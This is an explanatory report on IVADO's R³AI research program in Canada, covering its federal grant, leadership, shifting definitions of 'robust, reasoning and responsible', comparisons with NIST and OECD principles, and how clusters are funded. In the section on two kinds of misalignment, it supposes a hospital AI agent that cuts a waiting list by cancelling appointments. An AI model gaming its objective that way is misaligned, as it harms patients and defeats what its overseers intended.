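# IVADO's R³AI program on robust, reasoning and responsible AI

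## IVADO and the federal grant behind the program

R³AI (IAR3 in French) is a seven-year Canadian research program on artificial intelligence. The name stands for robust, reasoning and responsible, the qualities its founders want AI systems to have. IVADO, a consortium of five Quebec universities and outside partners, runs the program on a federal grant of C$124.5 million, which it announced on 28 April 2023 (IVADO, 2023). The grant pays for research in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules), for work on the ethics, law and management of AI, and for projects that use AI to find new molecules, respond to environmental emergencies, improve health systems and manage supply chains. Ten thematic teams, called research clusters, carry out the work, and one of them studies AI safety and alignment.

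The official abstract of *R3AI*, the Canada First Research Excellence Fund grant, justifies the program by citing two obstacles. The first is that current AI is not robust enough in "out-of-distribution" settings, where data differ systematically from the data a system was trained on. For instance, a model trained to read scans from one hospital's machines may do badly on scans from another's. The second is a "misalignment" between how organizations deploy AI and the ethical, organizational, social, cultural and legal factors that should frame its use.

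Alignment has a narrower meaning in AI safety, the research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through failure, misuse or loss of human control. In that field, it means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The abstract describes a mismatch between the technology and the society around it, and proposes a "science of AI adoption" that includes work with end users, underrepresented groups and Indigenous Peoples. It does not discuss what goals a system might acquire for itself, so its use of the word is not evidence that the program set out to do alignment research in the technical sense.

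### What the federal fund pays for

The Canada First Research Excellence Fund (CFREF), created in 2014, gives large grants to universities, colleges and polytechnics to build up fields in which they are already strong. According to the Government of Canada (2023), the fund spends about C$200 million a year and aims to help Canadian institutions compete for talent and partnerships, make breakthrough discoveries, and carry out "large-scale, transformational and forward-thinking institutional strategies". It awards grants through a competition held every seven years, with independent, international and multidisciplinary peer review. A secretariat at the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council administers the fund for that council and its two sister agencies, which support health research and natural sciences and engineering.

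The funding round in which IVADO won its grant distributed C$1.4 billion among 11 initiatives, an average of about C$127 million each, which is close to what R³AI received. Other initiatives dealt with brain and heart diseases or with cutting carbon emissions in communities. The fund's stated purpose is not specific to AI, let alone AI safety, and a grant for an institutional strategy allows a much wider range of work than a grant for a single project. This probably partly explains why one program can include both neuroscience-inspired machine learning and supply-chain logistics.

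### IVADO, Mila and IVADO Labs

IVADO began as the Institute for Data Valorization. Université de Montréal founded it with its two affiliated schools, Polytechnique Montréal (engineering) and HEC Montréal (business). Université Laval in Quebec City and McGill University in Montreal had joined as institutional partners by the time of the R³AI application. Université de Montréal still leads the consortium, which also brings together research centres, government bodies and companies. IVADO describes itself as the largest interdisciplinary consortium for AI research, training and knowledge translation in Canada.

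IVADO is easy to confuse with Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, which is also in Montreal. Mila is a research centre that specializes in machine learning, and it is one of several centres that IVADO brings together. IVADO funds collaborative research and connects researchers with industry, but it is not a research centre itself. It explains in *Our answers to your most frequently asked questions* that it conducts no research projects at its own institute and does not directly host interns, fellows or students.

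IVADO and Mila are hard to tell apart from outside because many of the same people work in both. IVADO's scientific director, Aaron Courville, is a founding member of Mila. Christopher Pal, who joined the scientific leadership in 2026, is a senior academic member there, and Danilo Bzdok, who helps direct the research programs, holds his AI chair at Mila. All three hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which belong to a separate federal program, the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The government started that strategy in 2017 with C$125 million, in partnership with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), and committed more than C$443 million to a second phase in its 2021 budget. A Mila professor's participation in R³AI therefore doesn't establish who funded a given paper, since the money may have come from R³AI, the national strategy, a company, or some mixture of them.

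IVADO Labs builds AI for paying clients, but the official abstract names it as the leader of the whole program and describes it as Université de Montréal's AI research and transfer institute. According to *IVADO LABS*, a promotional profile from Innovations of the World, the firm designs custom systems for companies, is particularly strong in supply chains, and had deployed more than 50 systems in five years. Hélène Desmarais, a business executive, and Andrea Lodi, a specialist in mathematical optimization, founded the firm. In *IVADO Labs*, an entry on the events platform Swapcard, the firm describes itself as an independent AI lab with over 140 colleagues.

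IVADO says it has close ties with IVADO Labs but that they are "two different entities", in separate buildings. It explains their division of labour using technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale from basic scientific research to a product on the market. IVADO works on levels 1 to 5, as far as proof of concept. IVADO Labs works on levels 5 to 9, from development to market launch, and is one of the main execution partners of SCALE AI, Canada's government-backed supply-chain cluster (unrelated to the American data company Scale AI).

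The abstract is almost certainly wrong to name IVADO Labs as the program's leader. Its description of the leader as a university's research and transfer institute fits IVADO much better than a firm that sells AI systems. SDGs Universities' *Towards a ‘robust, reasoning and responsible’ AI*, an interview with IVADO's chief executive from the time of the application, describes IVADO in almost the same words. IVADO also names itself as the leader in its announcement of the award. This is an inference from conflicting documents, and IVADO Labs could still have some part in the program, since supply chains are one of the program's four areas of application.

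### From the first grant to 2030

IVADO came out of a grant from the same federal fund, CFREF, which in 2016 awarded C$93 million to a project called *Données au service des Canadiens* (roughly, data in the service of Canadians). Gilles Savard was IVADO's chief executive from the beginning until the end of July 2021. As IVADO (2021) announced, Luc Vinet, a mathematical physicist, took over on 2 August.

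Université de Montréal and the four partner institutions submitted the R³AI application on 31 August 2022, a little more than a year after Vinet's arrival. Three months later, at the end of November, OpenAI released ChatGPT and made large language models familiar to the public. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Machine-learning researchers in Montreal certainly knew of such models before ChatGPT, but the planners designed R³AI before these models came to dominate the field, which helps explain the program's focus. The abstract does not mention LLMs. Its technical proposal is to bring AI researchers together with cognitive neuroscientists to understand and narrow the gap between current AI and human intelligence.

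François-Philippe Champagne, then the federal minister of innovation, science and industry, announced the award on 28 April 2023. IVADO expected several hundred researchers to take part, including 48 professors whom the universities had yet to hire, and said that more than 150 businesses and civil-society groups had backed the proposal. It also expected the grant to attract further funding, bringing the total to C$500 million. The grant overlapped with IVADO's earlier federal grant, which ran until about the autumn of 2024.

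The cluster on AI safety and alignment was in place by March 2025. IVADO's notice from that month, *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (2025), lists Bengio as co-leader of "Research Regroupement 10" (Regroupement is the French name for a cluster). According to the notice, he was also helping to organize a thematic semester on large language models, so by then the program included the technology that its abstract had left out.

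The program's seven years, counted from the award, end in 2030. If CFREF keeps to its seven-year cycle, the next competition should take place at about the same time, and IVADO would presumably have to compete again for any successor to R³AI.

### Who leads the program

According to IVADO (2025), Vinet created R³AI with Yoshua Bengio. Vinet had been provost of McGill from 1999 to 2005 and rector of Université de Montréal from 2005 to 2010, and had twice directed the Centre de recherches mathématiques, a mathematics institute in Montreal. Bengio, a professor of computer science at Université de Montréal, is a pioneer of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers and underlies most current AI. As IVADO's scientific director, he provided much of the program's scientific vision.

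The grant also paid for a larger management team. In October 2023, IVADO (2023) created four scientific co-director posts. Bzdok, who trained in medicine and computer science, took charge of research programs and the scientific strategy for R³AI. Aurélie Labbe, a statistician at HEC Montréal, took on relations with the five universities. Foutse Khomh, a software engineer at Polytechnique Montréal who works on the reliability of machine-learning systems, became responsible for scientific and international activities. Véronique Guèvremont, a law professor at Université Laval, took charge of the human and social sciences side of the program and the strategies for equity, diversity and inclusion and for engagement with Indigenous communities. Courville joined the team as scientific advisor on machine learning.

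In March 2025 Bengio gave up the scientific directorship to spend more time on AI safety research and international AI policy. He stayed on as special advisor and founding scientific director, kept his seat on the scientific committee and continued to co-lead the safety cluster. Courville replaced him, first as interim director while IVADO invited applications for the post. IVADO appointed him permanently on 30 April (IVADO, 2025).

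Courville's appointment kept the direction of research close to what it had been under Bengio. The two wrote the textbook *Deep Learning* with Ian Goodfellow and are professors in the same department. Courville works on deep generative models, which learn to produce new examples of the data they have seen, and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He also holds a Canada Research Chair in systematic generalization, which is close to the problem of robustness in the program's abstract. When he was appointed, he said his priority would be a strong connection between IVADO and the academic research communities, and he spoke of leadership on ethics and interdisciplinarity. He did not mention safety, the subject for which Bengio had stepped aside, in his published remarks.

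Polytechnique Montréal made Khomh its director of research and innovation, as IVADO reported in *Foutse Khomh appointed Director of Research and Innovation at Polytechnique Montréal* (2025). On 12 March 2026 Pal took over Khomh's duties at IVADO on an interim basis. Pal is a professor at Polytechnique Montréal and a researcher at the software company ServiceNow who works on large-scale language modelling and generative models. He is one of the co-directors under Courville and does not share Courville's job, though the title of IVADO's *Christopher Pal Appointed Interim Co-Scientific Director* (2026) could suggest that he does. IVADO still lists Courville as scientific director on its governance page.

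Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin is now IVADO's chief executive. Her predecessor, Vinet, had agreed in June 2025 to stay for one more year, until 31 May 2026. On 1 June, CIRANO (2026), a Montreal organizational research centre she had led since 2016, announced that she would start at IVADO on 1 September. IVADO's governance page lists a deputy chief executive, Mélanie Bosc, but no chief executive, so it seems to date from around the three-month gap between the two terms.

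De Marcellis-Warin, a professor at Polytechnique Montréal, has a master's degree in applied mathematics and a doctorate in management science. According to IVADO's *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin*, she studies risk management, the governance and responsible adoption of AI, its effects on work and skills, and public attitudes to new technology. She contributed to the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, a statement of ethical principles, and helped create OBVIA, a Quebec-based observatory on the effects of AI on society. Her research therefore belongs to the adoption half of R³AI, and Courville's to the machine learning half.

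## What "robust", "reasoning" and "responsible" mean in the program

IVADO chose the words "robust", "reasoning" and "responsible" before it had the grant. Marie-Josée Hébert, who then chaired its board, used them in *A world-class AI research and transfer institute*, IVADO's annual report for the year to March 2022. She set the goal of AI that is "robust, reasoning, and responsible all at once" and called all three qualities indispensable. To achieve this, IVADO would work more closely with neuroscientists to make AI more like human intelligence, and would build in the principles of responsible innovation that Montreal promotes.

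The words have stayed the same since, but IVADO has explained them to many audiences, and the explanations don't quite match. The abstract on the Canada First Research Excellence Fund's website describes the program as the universities proposed it. IVADO gave each word a one-line definition when it announced the award in April 2023, and Polytechnique Montréal's *Canada First Research Excellence Fund announces major new investment in artificial intelligence* (2023) has almost the same lines. Bengio explained the words again at the launch event that June, according to IVADO's *Towards a better digital future* (2023). IVADO's French brochure from February 2024, *Moteur d’une IA robuste, raisonnante et responsable*, has fuller definitions, and IVADO reuses much of their wording on its current program vision page.

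| Document | Robust AI | Reasoning AI | Responsible AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant abstract | Works on data unlike its training data | No definition; the aim is to narrow the gap with human intelligence | Fits its ethical, organizational, social, cultural and legal setting |
| IVADO, April 2023 | Relies on sound models and applications | Is explainable, causal and modular | Is ethical and inclusive |
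| IVADO, June 2023 | Adapts to new and unfamiliar data | Is not a black box | Does not pass on or amplify biases |
| IVADO, February 2024 | Adapts quickly and adequately to new contexts | Understands the world and can explain its decisions | Avoids discrimination, job losses and high environmental costs |
| IVADO, current page | Adapts quickly and appropriately to new contexts | Understands the world, explains its decisions, imitates the brain | Is ethical, inclusive and equitable, with regard to the environment, jobs and representativeness |

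### Robust

The meaning of "robust" has changed least. Nearly every version concerns how a system performs in conditions its training did not cover. The April 2023 line about "sound models and applications" is vaguer, since a model can be sound in the one hospital where engineers trained it and still fail elsewhere. The line was probably simplified for the press. On the same day, Christian Gagné, who directs Université Laval's institute for AI and data, gave the usual meaning in the university's *Vers une intelligence artificielle robuste, raisonnante et responsable* (2023). He described systems that work in real conditions, with data that was not used to train them in the laboratory.

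The wording changes slightly, from new "data" in the abstract and Bengio's talk to new "contexts" in the brochure and on the vision page. Researchers can test for the earlier meaning by training a model on one dataset and measuring how much worse it does on another. A new context could also be a new group of users, a new law or a new purpose, for which there is no comparably simple test. Machine-learning researchers use narrower definitions in their own papers.

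### Reasoning

"Reasoning" is the least settled of the three. The abstract has the word in its title but doesn't define it. In April 2023 IVADO defined it by three technical properties. An explainable system is one whose decisions people can understand. A causal model represents what brings about what, so it can predict the result of an intervention as well as spot a correlation. A modular system consists of parts with separate jobs, which engineers can examine or replace one at a time. Two months later Bengio mentioned only the black box. In the brochure, IVADO also leaves out the causal and modular properties and asks for an understanding of the world. The current page adds algorithms that imitate the human brain. *The future of AI will be robust, reasoning and responsible* (2024), IVADO's notice about a magazine interview with Vinet and Bengio, doesn't define the three words separately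 and again gives the aim as bridging the gap between artificial and human intelligence.

Explanation is the constant element, but IVADO uses "reasoning" to cover two goals. It wants systems that can reason, and it wants people to be able to see how a system reached its answer. A system can meet one goal without the other. A loan rule made of five yes-or-no questions is completely transparent but does no real reasoning, while a neural network may solve a hard problem by steps that nobody can follow.

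Explanation also has two senses here. In the brochure and on the vision page, the system explains itself. Gagné described researchers studying how a system works internally so that they could design better systems and certify them before they are used. His version is more demanding, and I think it's more useful for safety, because a language model can write a fluent account of its answer that doesn't match the computation behind it.

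IVADO's English wording has also varied between "reasoning" and "reasoned". The French word is *raisonnante*, which describes something that reasons. The April 2023 announcement and IVADO's *R³AI regroupements of research to support the advancement of AI knowledge* both use "reasoned", but a reasoned decision is one that comes with reasons. The two English words differ in roughly the way that a capable system differs from an explainable one.

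### Responsible

The meaning of "responsible" has broadened. In April 2023 it meant "ethical and inclusive". In a companion announcement (IVADO, 2023), IVADO promised to prevent the dangers of AI systems and gave built-in bias as its example. Bengio also spoke of bias in June, though IVADO's English report of his talk calls the defect a "lack of accountability". This odd name for bias may come from translation, since the French *responsabilité* can mean either responsibility or accountability. The brochure still lists discrimination and adds upheaval in the labour market, the possible disappearance of jobs and a very high environmental impact.

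The universities widened the meaning of "responsible" to include governance. Lyse Langlois, who directed the observatory OBVIA, told Université Laval that ethical reflection should come before design and ideally involve several disciplines. She wanted governance that takes account of everyone with a stake in the technology, including civil society. HEC Montréal (2024) named professors to lead two clusters that reflect this wider meaning, one on "Implementation Science and Responsible Governance" and another on ethics, equity, diversity and inclusion (EDI), and Indigenous engagement. In its latest EDI plan, IVADO (2026) calls for responsibility proportional to the technology's influence, with attention to the inequalities that AI can reproduce or amplify.

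Bias and inclusion appear in almost every version of "responsible", but the word now also covers at least three other things: effects on jobs and the environment, good governance, and wider adoption, since IVADO regularly speaks of "responsible adoption" as a single goal.

These aims can conflict. A warehouse that adopts an AI scheduling system may need fewer planners, and running more models takes more electricity. The governance that Langlois described takes time before release, and a company in a hurry to adopt a new tool will not want to wait. In some cases the aims go together. IVADO's favourite example in April 2023 was BrainBox AI, whose software manages heating, ventilation and air conditioning. IVADO said that Quebec companies had used it to cut their buildings' carbon footprint by up to 40 per cent, but that figure is a maximum and doesn't show the typical reduction.

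None of IVADO's definitions ranks fairness, jobs, the environment and governance. IVADO comes closest in its brochure, where it promises priority attention to equity, diversity and inclusion. The vision page suggests a different order, in which AI has to be responsible before it can benefit society as a whole. On that reading, wider adoption is the goal, and the four concerns limit how organizations may pursue it.

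If those limits are meaningful, some systems will fail to meet them, and organizations should not use those systems. Gagné's idea of certification implies this. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explicitly asks everyone who builds or uses AI to decide whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool. IVADO's definitions do not mention the possibility that an organization should not use AI.

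### Two kinds of misalignment

The "misalignment" between AI and its social setting described in the abstract belongs under "responsible". It is largely separate from the problem of a system pursuing the wrong goal, and either can occur without the other.

Suppose a bank wants a program that turns down applicants from poor districts, and its engineers build one. The program is aligned in the technical sense, because it does what its designers intended, but badly misaligned in the abstract's sense. Now suppose a hospital consults its patients, obeys privacy law and trains its nurses before it installs an AI agent to shorten the waiting list, and the agent learns to do this by cancelling appointments. The hospital has taken care over ethics, law and the people affected, but the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

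The difference matters because different people can fix each problem. Lawyers, managers and community groups can change the bank's policy. They could switch off the hospital's agent, but repairing it takes technical methods for finding and changing the goals a trained model pursues. Only the technical work counts as alignment research. In its companion announcement of April 2023, IVADO promised nine research groups and named eight, none of them on alignment or safety. The safety cluster came later and has its own definition of misalignment.

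### The argument from adoption

IVADO's case for the program is mostly about benefits that society is missing, and much less about danger. The grant's full title ends with "and its Adoption". Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI could bring large benefits to society, the economy and the environment.
2. Two obstacles hold the benefits back. AI systems are brittle in unfamiliar conditions, and organizations deploy them in ways that fit badly with ethics, law and the people affected.
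3. Research can remove both obstacles. Machine learning combined with cognitive neuroscience can make systems less brittle, and a "science of AI adoption" can improve the fit with society.
4. Organizations will then adopt more AI, and society will get the benefits.

In April 2023, Vinet said that R³AI would "increase AI adoption in all sectors". In his message for the 2023–2024 annual report, IVADO's chief executive called the program a plan to change AI paradigms "to increase responsible adoption" and foster innovation. The aim given in the brochure is for society to fully adopt an AI centred on human needs.

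AI could bring large benefits, but it is less clear whether brittleness and poor fit are what hold them back. IVADO's evidence that they do is its own experience since 2016 with hundreds of partner organizations, where it saw AI that coped badly with the unexpected, could not justify its decisions and was adopted without enough thought about the consequences. Its account is plausible, since a hospital, for example, has good reason to refuse a tool that works only on last year's patients.

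ChatGPT is a problem for this part of the argument. Langlois pointed out in April 2023 that its makers had developed it in a laboratory and released it without taking the time to assess and reduce its effects. The public took it up anyway. So brittleness and poor fit do not always prevent adoption, and sometimes they make its results worse instead. IVADO says that the rapid rise of foundation models (large general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT) and AI agents has only confirmed the relevance of its vision. I think that's right if the aim is to make adoption less harmful, but doubtful if the aim is to get organizations to adopt AI that they would otherwise refuse. The argument would be stronger if IVADO said that people will adopt AI without encouragement, so research should make it safer and fairer.

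IVADO writes that algorithms that imitate the human brain would make AI much easier to deploy and would build trust in it, but a more brain-like system could be more robust and just as opaque. The brain is a reasonable place to look for robustness, since people often cope well with situations they have never faced. It is a much less promising model for explainable AI, because neuroscientists cannot determine a person's reasons from their neurons, and people are often wrong about their own motives.

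The final step, from trustworthy systems to adoption to benefit, is common in AI policy. It appears in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental AI standard, in which member countries recognize trustworthiness as "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI". This step leaves out who adopts the systems and for what purpose.

### Two test cases

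A home insurer might use a model that predicts claims accurately in every Canadian city, and tell each customer that the premium depends on the age of the roof, the distance to the nearest fire station and the neighbourhood. It might also charge more in several mostly Black neighbourhoods, where decades of discrimination have left older houses and slower fire services. Those higher premiums would follow from correct predictions, but people who suffered from the discrimination would pay extra because of it.

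The "robust" requirement does not rule this model out, because the model works everywhere. Nor does the "reasoning" requirement, because the model can explain its prices. A causal model would still charge more where fire services are slow, because slow fire services cause bigger losses. It would ignore the neighbourhood if the neighbourhood were only a stand-in for race.

Of the three terms, only "responsible" rules out discriminatory results. IVADO has said from the start that AI should be inclusive, equitable and free of them, but it has not said how to tell discrimination from ordinary pricing. Insurers charge people different amounts because their risks differ, and not every difference is unjust. NIST notes that fairness is hard to define because ideas of it differ between cultures and applications. An explanation can't settle whether a price is discriminatory, but it can help a customer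 or regulator challenge the price by showing, for example, that the customer's neighbourhood raised it.

*The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (Smith, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. Researchers found that an algorithm widely used in American hospitals assigned Black patients half the care of equally sick White patients. Unlike the insurer's model, that algorithm was, in effect, also wrong about how much care people needed, so a better measure of need might have exposed the problem.

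In the other case, a language model works reliably in dozens of languages and explains its answers well, but fraudsters use it to write messages that appear to come from the victim's bank.

If anything, robustness makes this worse, because a model that adapts quickly to new contexts also adapts quickly to new victims. Better reasoning does too, because a model that understands the world better writes better messages. The gang's use of the model is not "responsible", since IVADO wants people to deploy AI ethically, but IVADO says little about what the word requires of the company that built the model. Its examples of social impact are environmental costs, the labour market and representativeness, and a company could do well on all of these without ever checking who its customers are. The list on the vision page ends with "and so on", so a generous reader could add misuse to it. I think none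 of the three terms, as written, clearly rules the case out.

The brochure's definition of "responsible" includes only discrimination from the risks Bengio later listed, though someone at IVADO must have thought of the others. The brochure carries Bengio's name beside Vinet's, and two months after it appeared, University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024) listed systemic discrimination, fraud, disinformation, national security and loss of control over AI systems among the risks that worried him. The Government of Canada's *Le gouvernement du Canada investit dans la recherche sur l’utilisation responsable*, its announcement of the grant, also spoke of protecting Canadians against a whole variety of threats.

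### Official definitions of trustworthy AI

The OECD has five principles for trustworthy AI: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. NIST lists seven characteristics. Systems should be accurate and dependable; safe; secure and able to recover from attacks and shocks; transparent about what they did and who answers for it; explainable, both in how they reached an output and in what it means; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias kept under control.

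Both lists explicitly cover both test cases. The insurer's case falls under non-discrimination in the OECD's list and fairness in NIST's. For the fraudsters' case, the OECD wants AI systems to work safely under "foreseeable use or misuse" and asks the people who develop and run them for safeguards against intentional misuse, which its members added in 2024. NIST puts misuse under resilience, which it says has to cover unexpected or hostile use of a model as well as unusual data.

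NIST and the OECD also expect more of robust systems than IVADO does. NIST borrows a definition from an international standard, under which a robust system keeps performing equally well as circumstances change, and this is close to IVADO's. NIST adds that a system in an unexpected setting should minimize potential harm to people, which will sometimes mean doing less or stopping. The OECD says people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that shows undesired behaviour. IVADO's definitions say systems should adapt but don't mention switching them off. For AI safety, this is probably the most important omission from its definitions of the three words.

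In other respects, IVADO asks for as much as NIST and the OECD, or more. NIST's seven characteristics omit jobs and mention the environment only as something a safe system must not endanger, while the OECD covers both. IVADO also wants AI to understand the world, which it believes will take a kind of AI that researchers have not yet invented. NIST and the OECD don't ask for this. They want people to have useful information about how a system reached its output, which a company can provide today.

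That difference of purpose makes the comparison a little unfair. The OECD and NIST wrote long guidance for organizations that already build and use AI, while IVADO needed a name for a research program. NIST's list also isn't final, because the agency is revising the framework. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reported in February that the US Commerce Department was preparing changes to align it with the Trump administration's AI agenda.

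### Is the label too broad?

One objection to the label "robust, reasoning and responsible" is that it can't help anyone choose between projects, because almost any serious AI project could claim to be one of the three. For example, a study of bias in medical records and a study of deceptive language models would both fit, and IVADO couldn't use the three words to decide which matters more.

No prominent critic of R³AI seems to have made this objection in print. NIST makes a similar point about its own list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which it explains over several pages. It warns that the characteristics can conflict, for instance when a more accurate model is harder to interpret. According to NIST, analysis can show that such a trade-off exists and how large it is, but it can't settle what to do about it, because that depends on the values at stake. NIST asks organizations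 to make these decisions openly and give their reasons. R³AI's three words are less detailed than NIST's list, so they certainly leave such decisions open too.

IVADO also now applies the label more loosely. In 2022 Hébert wanted AI with all three qualities "all at once", but IVADO now expects its clusters to "collectively contribute" to robust, reasoned and responsible AI and to its adoption. A team can therefore work on one quality and leave the others to other teams, and the health and supply-chain teams each interpret the terms in their own way. This is sensible for a program with well over a hundred researchers, but it also means that the program as a whole can have all three qualities even if no single system it produces has them all.

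Hébert and Vinet, by contrast, favor breadth. Both stressed in April 2023 that a change of this size needs many disciplines to pool their expertise. Vinet later wrote that IVADO had to draw on all fields of knowledge and involve all sectors of society, and claimed that its broad and interdisciplinary approach "continues to serve as a model". On this view, a narrower label would have excluded lawyers, doctors or logistics specialists.

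A neuroscientist and a lawyer in Montreal may mean different things by "reasoning", and IVADO's own documents would support either meaning. NIST, by contrast, created a common language for AI risks by defining its terms and publishing the definitions. *Attributes of the AI RMF* lists a common language among the aims of NIST's framework, and the American Bankers Association and other industry groups praised the framework for providing one when they defended it in February 2026.

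Breadth can bring people into one program, but IVADO then has to decide which projects to fund. In their reply, Hébert and Vinet explained why it needs many disciplines, but they did not say how the three words would help it make that decision.

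## How the money is divided and projects are chosen

A federal secretariat pays the C$124.5 million grant in quarterly instalments to Université de Montréal, which must keep it in a separate account. IVADO divides the money among programs such as research clusters, fellowships and small exploratory grants. Researchers who win a share then receive it through their own universities.

Under the Canada First Research Excellence Fund's administration guide, a grant lasts seven years, with one more year to wind down, and is not renewable. Universities may spend at most 25 per cent of it on indirect costs (overheads such as buildings and administration), or about C$31.1 million for R³AI. They need the secretariat's approval before they drop an objective in their application, add a new one, or move more than 20 per cent of a budget item elsewhere.

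### Partner contributions

The federal grant is less than a quarter of the program's total funding, by IVADO's figures. In April 2023, IVADO (2023) put the total at C$500 million over seven years. According to HEC Montréal's *IVADO’s R3AI project receives $124.5 million grant from Canada First* (2023), the money beyond the grant would come from the "leverage effect" of the partners. In its February 2024 brochure, IVADO put the total at C$570.5 million, with C$124.5 million from the federal fund and C$446 million from partners.

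The grant stayed the same, so the whole increase of C$70.5 million comes from the partners. IVADO has not explained the increase. The first figure may have been a cautious, rounded estimate, or partners may have pledged more in the meantime.

The partners are the five universities and about 150 research centres, companies, public bodies and non-profit groups. Much of their contribution is probably not cash that IVADO can hand out. The federal fund accepts contributions in kind, such as staff time or equipment, and expects companies to pay for their own participation. It also wants universities to eventually take over the salaries of professors hired with its grants.

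IVADO says in its 2023–2024 impact report that companies had invested C$8.4 million in collaborative research projects since April 2023. That is less than 2 per cent of C$446 million, but the C$8.4 million covers only one kind of contribution over less than two years. C$124.5 million is the safer figure for comparing R³AI with other research programs.

### What the federal grant pays for

The ten research clusters are the program's flagship, but they receive only about 24 per cent of the federal grant. IVADO gives them C$30 million over seven years and six full-time staff positions. The clusters had 176 co-leaders and researchers when they started in autumn 2024. Divided evenly, the money would come to about C$24,000 per person per year, roughly enough for each to support one graduate student.

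It isn't clear whether the C$20 million that IVADO has since set aside for clusters in 2027–2030 is part of the C$30 million. The words "over seven years" suggest it is, which would leave about C$10 million for the first phase, from 2024 to 2026. If it is additional, the clusters could receive up to C$50 million, or 40 per cent of the grant.

On the first reading, C$94.5 million is left for everything else. Even if overheads account for the full 25 per cent, at least C$63 million remains for other programs and running them. IVADO does not appear to have published a breakdown, and for most programs it has announced the number of awards but not the cost.

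| Program | Scale | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| Research clusters | Ten, with 176 researchers | C$30 million over seven years |
| Professorships | 48 planned, 21 filled in 2023 and 2024 | None |
| Postdoctoral fellowships | 11 projects chosen in 2024 | None |
| Research chairs | Six by September 2025 | None |
| Exploratory projects | First five of 2025 | C$488,000 |
| Supplements for Canada–France projects | Five researchers | C$300,000 over three years |

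The professorships probably cost the most of these, because each one means years of salary. The six chairs are for professors whom IVADO and Quebec's research funding agency consider future leaders. Their subjects include data management, machine translation, psychiatry, statistics, and the economics and ethics of AI, according to HEC Montréal's *IVADO announces the creation of six new research chairs in artificial intelligence* (2025).

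Exploratory projects let researchers try out an idea before asking for a larger grant. The five that IVADO (2025) announced in August 2025 received between C$88,000 and C$100,000 each. One team is designing error-correcting circuits for quantum computers, and another is using deepfake technology to hide patients' faces in videos of epileptic seizures. A third is turning data on melting Arctic ice into music and visual art to help young adults with anxiety about the environment. IVADO requires these projects to align with R³AI, so it evidently interprets "robust, reasoning and responsible" broadly.

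IVADO adds small supplements to some Canada–France research grants. The federal research councils and IVADO announced nearly C$3.3 million for ten joint projects with French teams. According to IVADO's *Canada-France partnership to support research on artificial intelligence* (2025), five of the Canadian researchers get an extra C$20,000 a year from IVADO. Two of the five work in Alberta, outside IVADO's own universities.

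IVADO also runs training courses and helps companies use academic research, but the federal grant doesn't pay for all of that. In May 2024 Quebec's economy ministry announced C$8 million for two of IVADO's technology-transfer programs until 2026. One, DémultiplIA, helps about 15 Quebec AI companies a year build research into their business, and applications for its third group opened in September (IVADO, 2026). The impact report covers R³AI, these activities and projects from an earlier funding program, so its totals overstate what the R³AI grant has paid for.

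### How IVADO chose the first clusters

In March 2024, IVADO named 35 co-leaders for its first ten clusters, chosen through several months of consultation among its scientific leadership, its member institutions and AI researchers (IVADO, 2024). It said it had also aimed for fair representation by gender, ethnicity, discipline and career level. It did not mention an open call, competing proposals or outside reviewers. The co-leaders and IVADO then worked out the detailed research programs with other researchers.

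The number of clusters was not yet final at the time. In its brochure from the month before, IVADO puts the number at nine in a list of key figures and at ten in the program description.

Fifteen of the 35 co-leaders came from Université de Montréal, six from McGill, five each from Polytechnique Montréal and HEC Montréal, and four from Université Laval. Eleven had been in the main teams of five projects under IVADO's previous strategic funding program, on subjects such as biodiversity, new molecules and health data. Three of the 35, Bengio, Khomh and Courville, held posts in IVADO's scientific leadership.

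This was a quick way to start a program whose themes the universities had mostly settled in their application, and the people chosen were well qualified. But researchers outside the network had no obvious way to propose a better plan. IVADO's scientific leaders also took part in the selection, which gave some of them clusters to lead.

### The competition for 2027–2030

IVADO announced the second round in June 2026 as an open competition, though it restricts who can lead a team (IVADO, 2026). The round offers up to C$20 million for about 8 to 12 clusters from 1 March 2027 to 28 February 2030. Existing clusters can apply to continue, with the same leaders or new ones.

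IVADO (2026) calls C$1.95 million per cluster an "indicative" limit in its English guidelines for applicants and a maximum in the French version. Ten clusters at that limit would cost C$19.5 million, almost the whole budget. Twelve clusters would get an average of about C$1.67 million each, so funding more clusters would probably leave less money for each one.

Together, the winning clusters must cover all ten existing themes, which IVADO describes as part of its commitment to the federal fund. IVADO may also add up to three new themes. If it funds 12 clusters and three are on new themes, the other nine must cover the ten existing ones, so at least one cluster must take on two.

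The process has these steps:

1. **Letter of intent, due 31 July 2026.** Each team submitted up to five pages in English or six in French, with a budget and CVs.
2. **Invitation, expected on 15 September 2026.** IVADO invites a limited number of teams to continue and gives feedback to everyone.
3. **Full proposal, due 19 November 2026.** Invited teams write up to eight and a half pages in English or ten in French. They can consult IVADO and attend networking events as they do so.
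4. **Decision, expected on 5 February 2027.**

IVADO expects a very high success rate among full proposals, according to its French guidelines, although it will still reject those that fall short on any criterion. The letter of intent is therefore probably the harder stage, and most of the selection may already be over. Invited teams had to agree to let IVADO publish their project titles, summaries and members, but no list seems to be public as of early October 2026.

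Each team is led by one principal investigator, with up to three co-principal investigators. All of them must work at one of IVADO's five universities. Other funded researchers can come from any Canadian university. Companies, community groups and foreign researchers can take part, but without funding. At least 10 per cent of the budget must support researchers within five years of their doctorate or first independent post.

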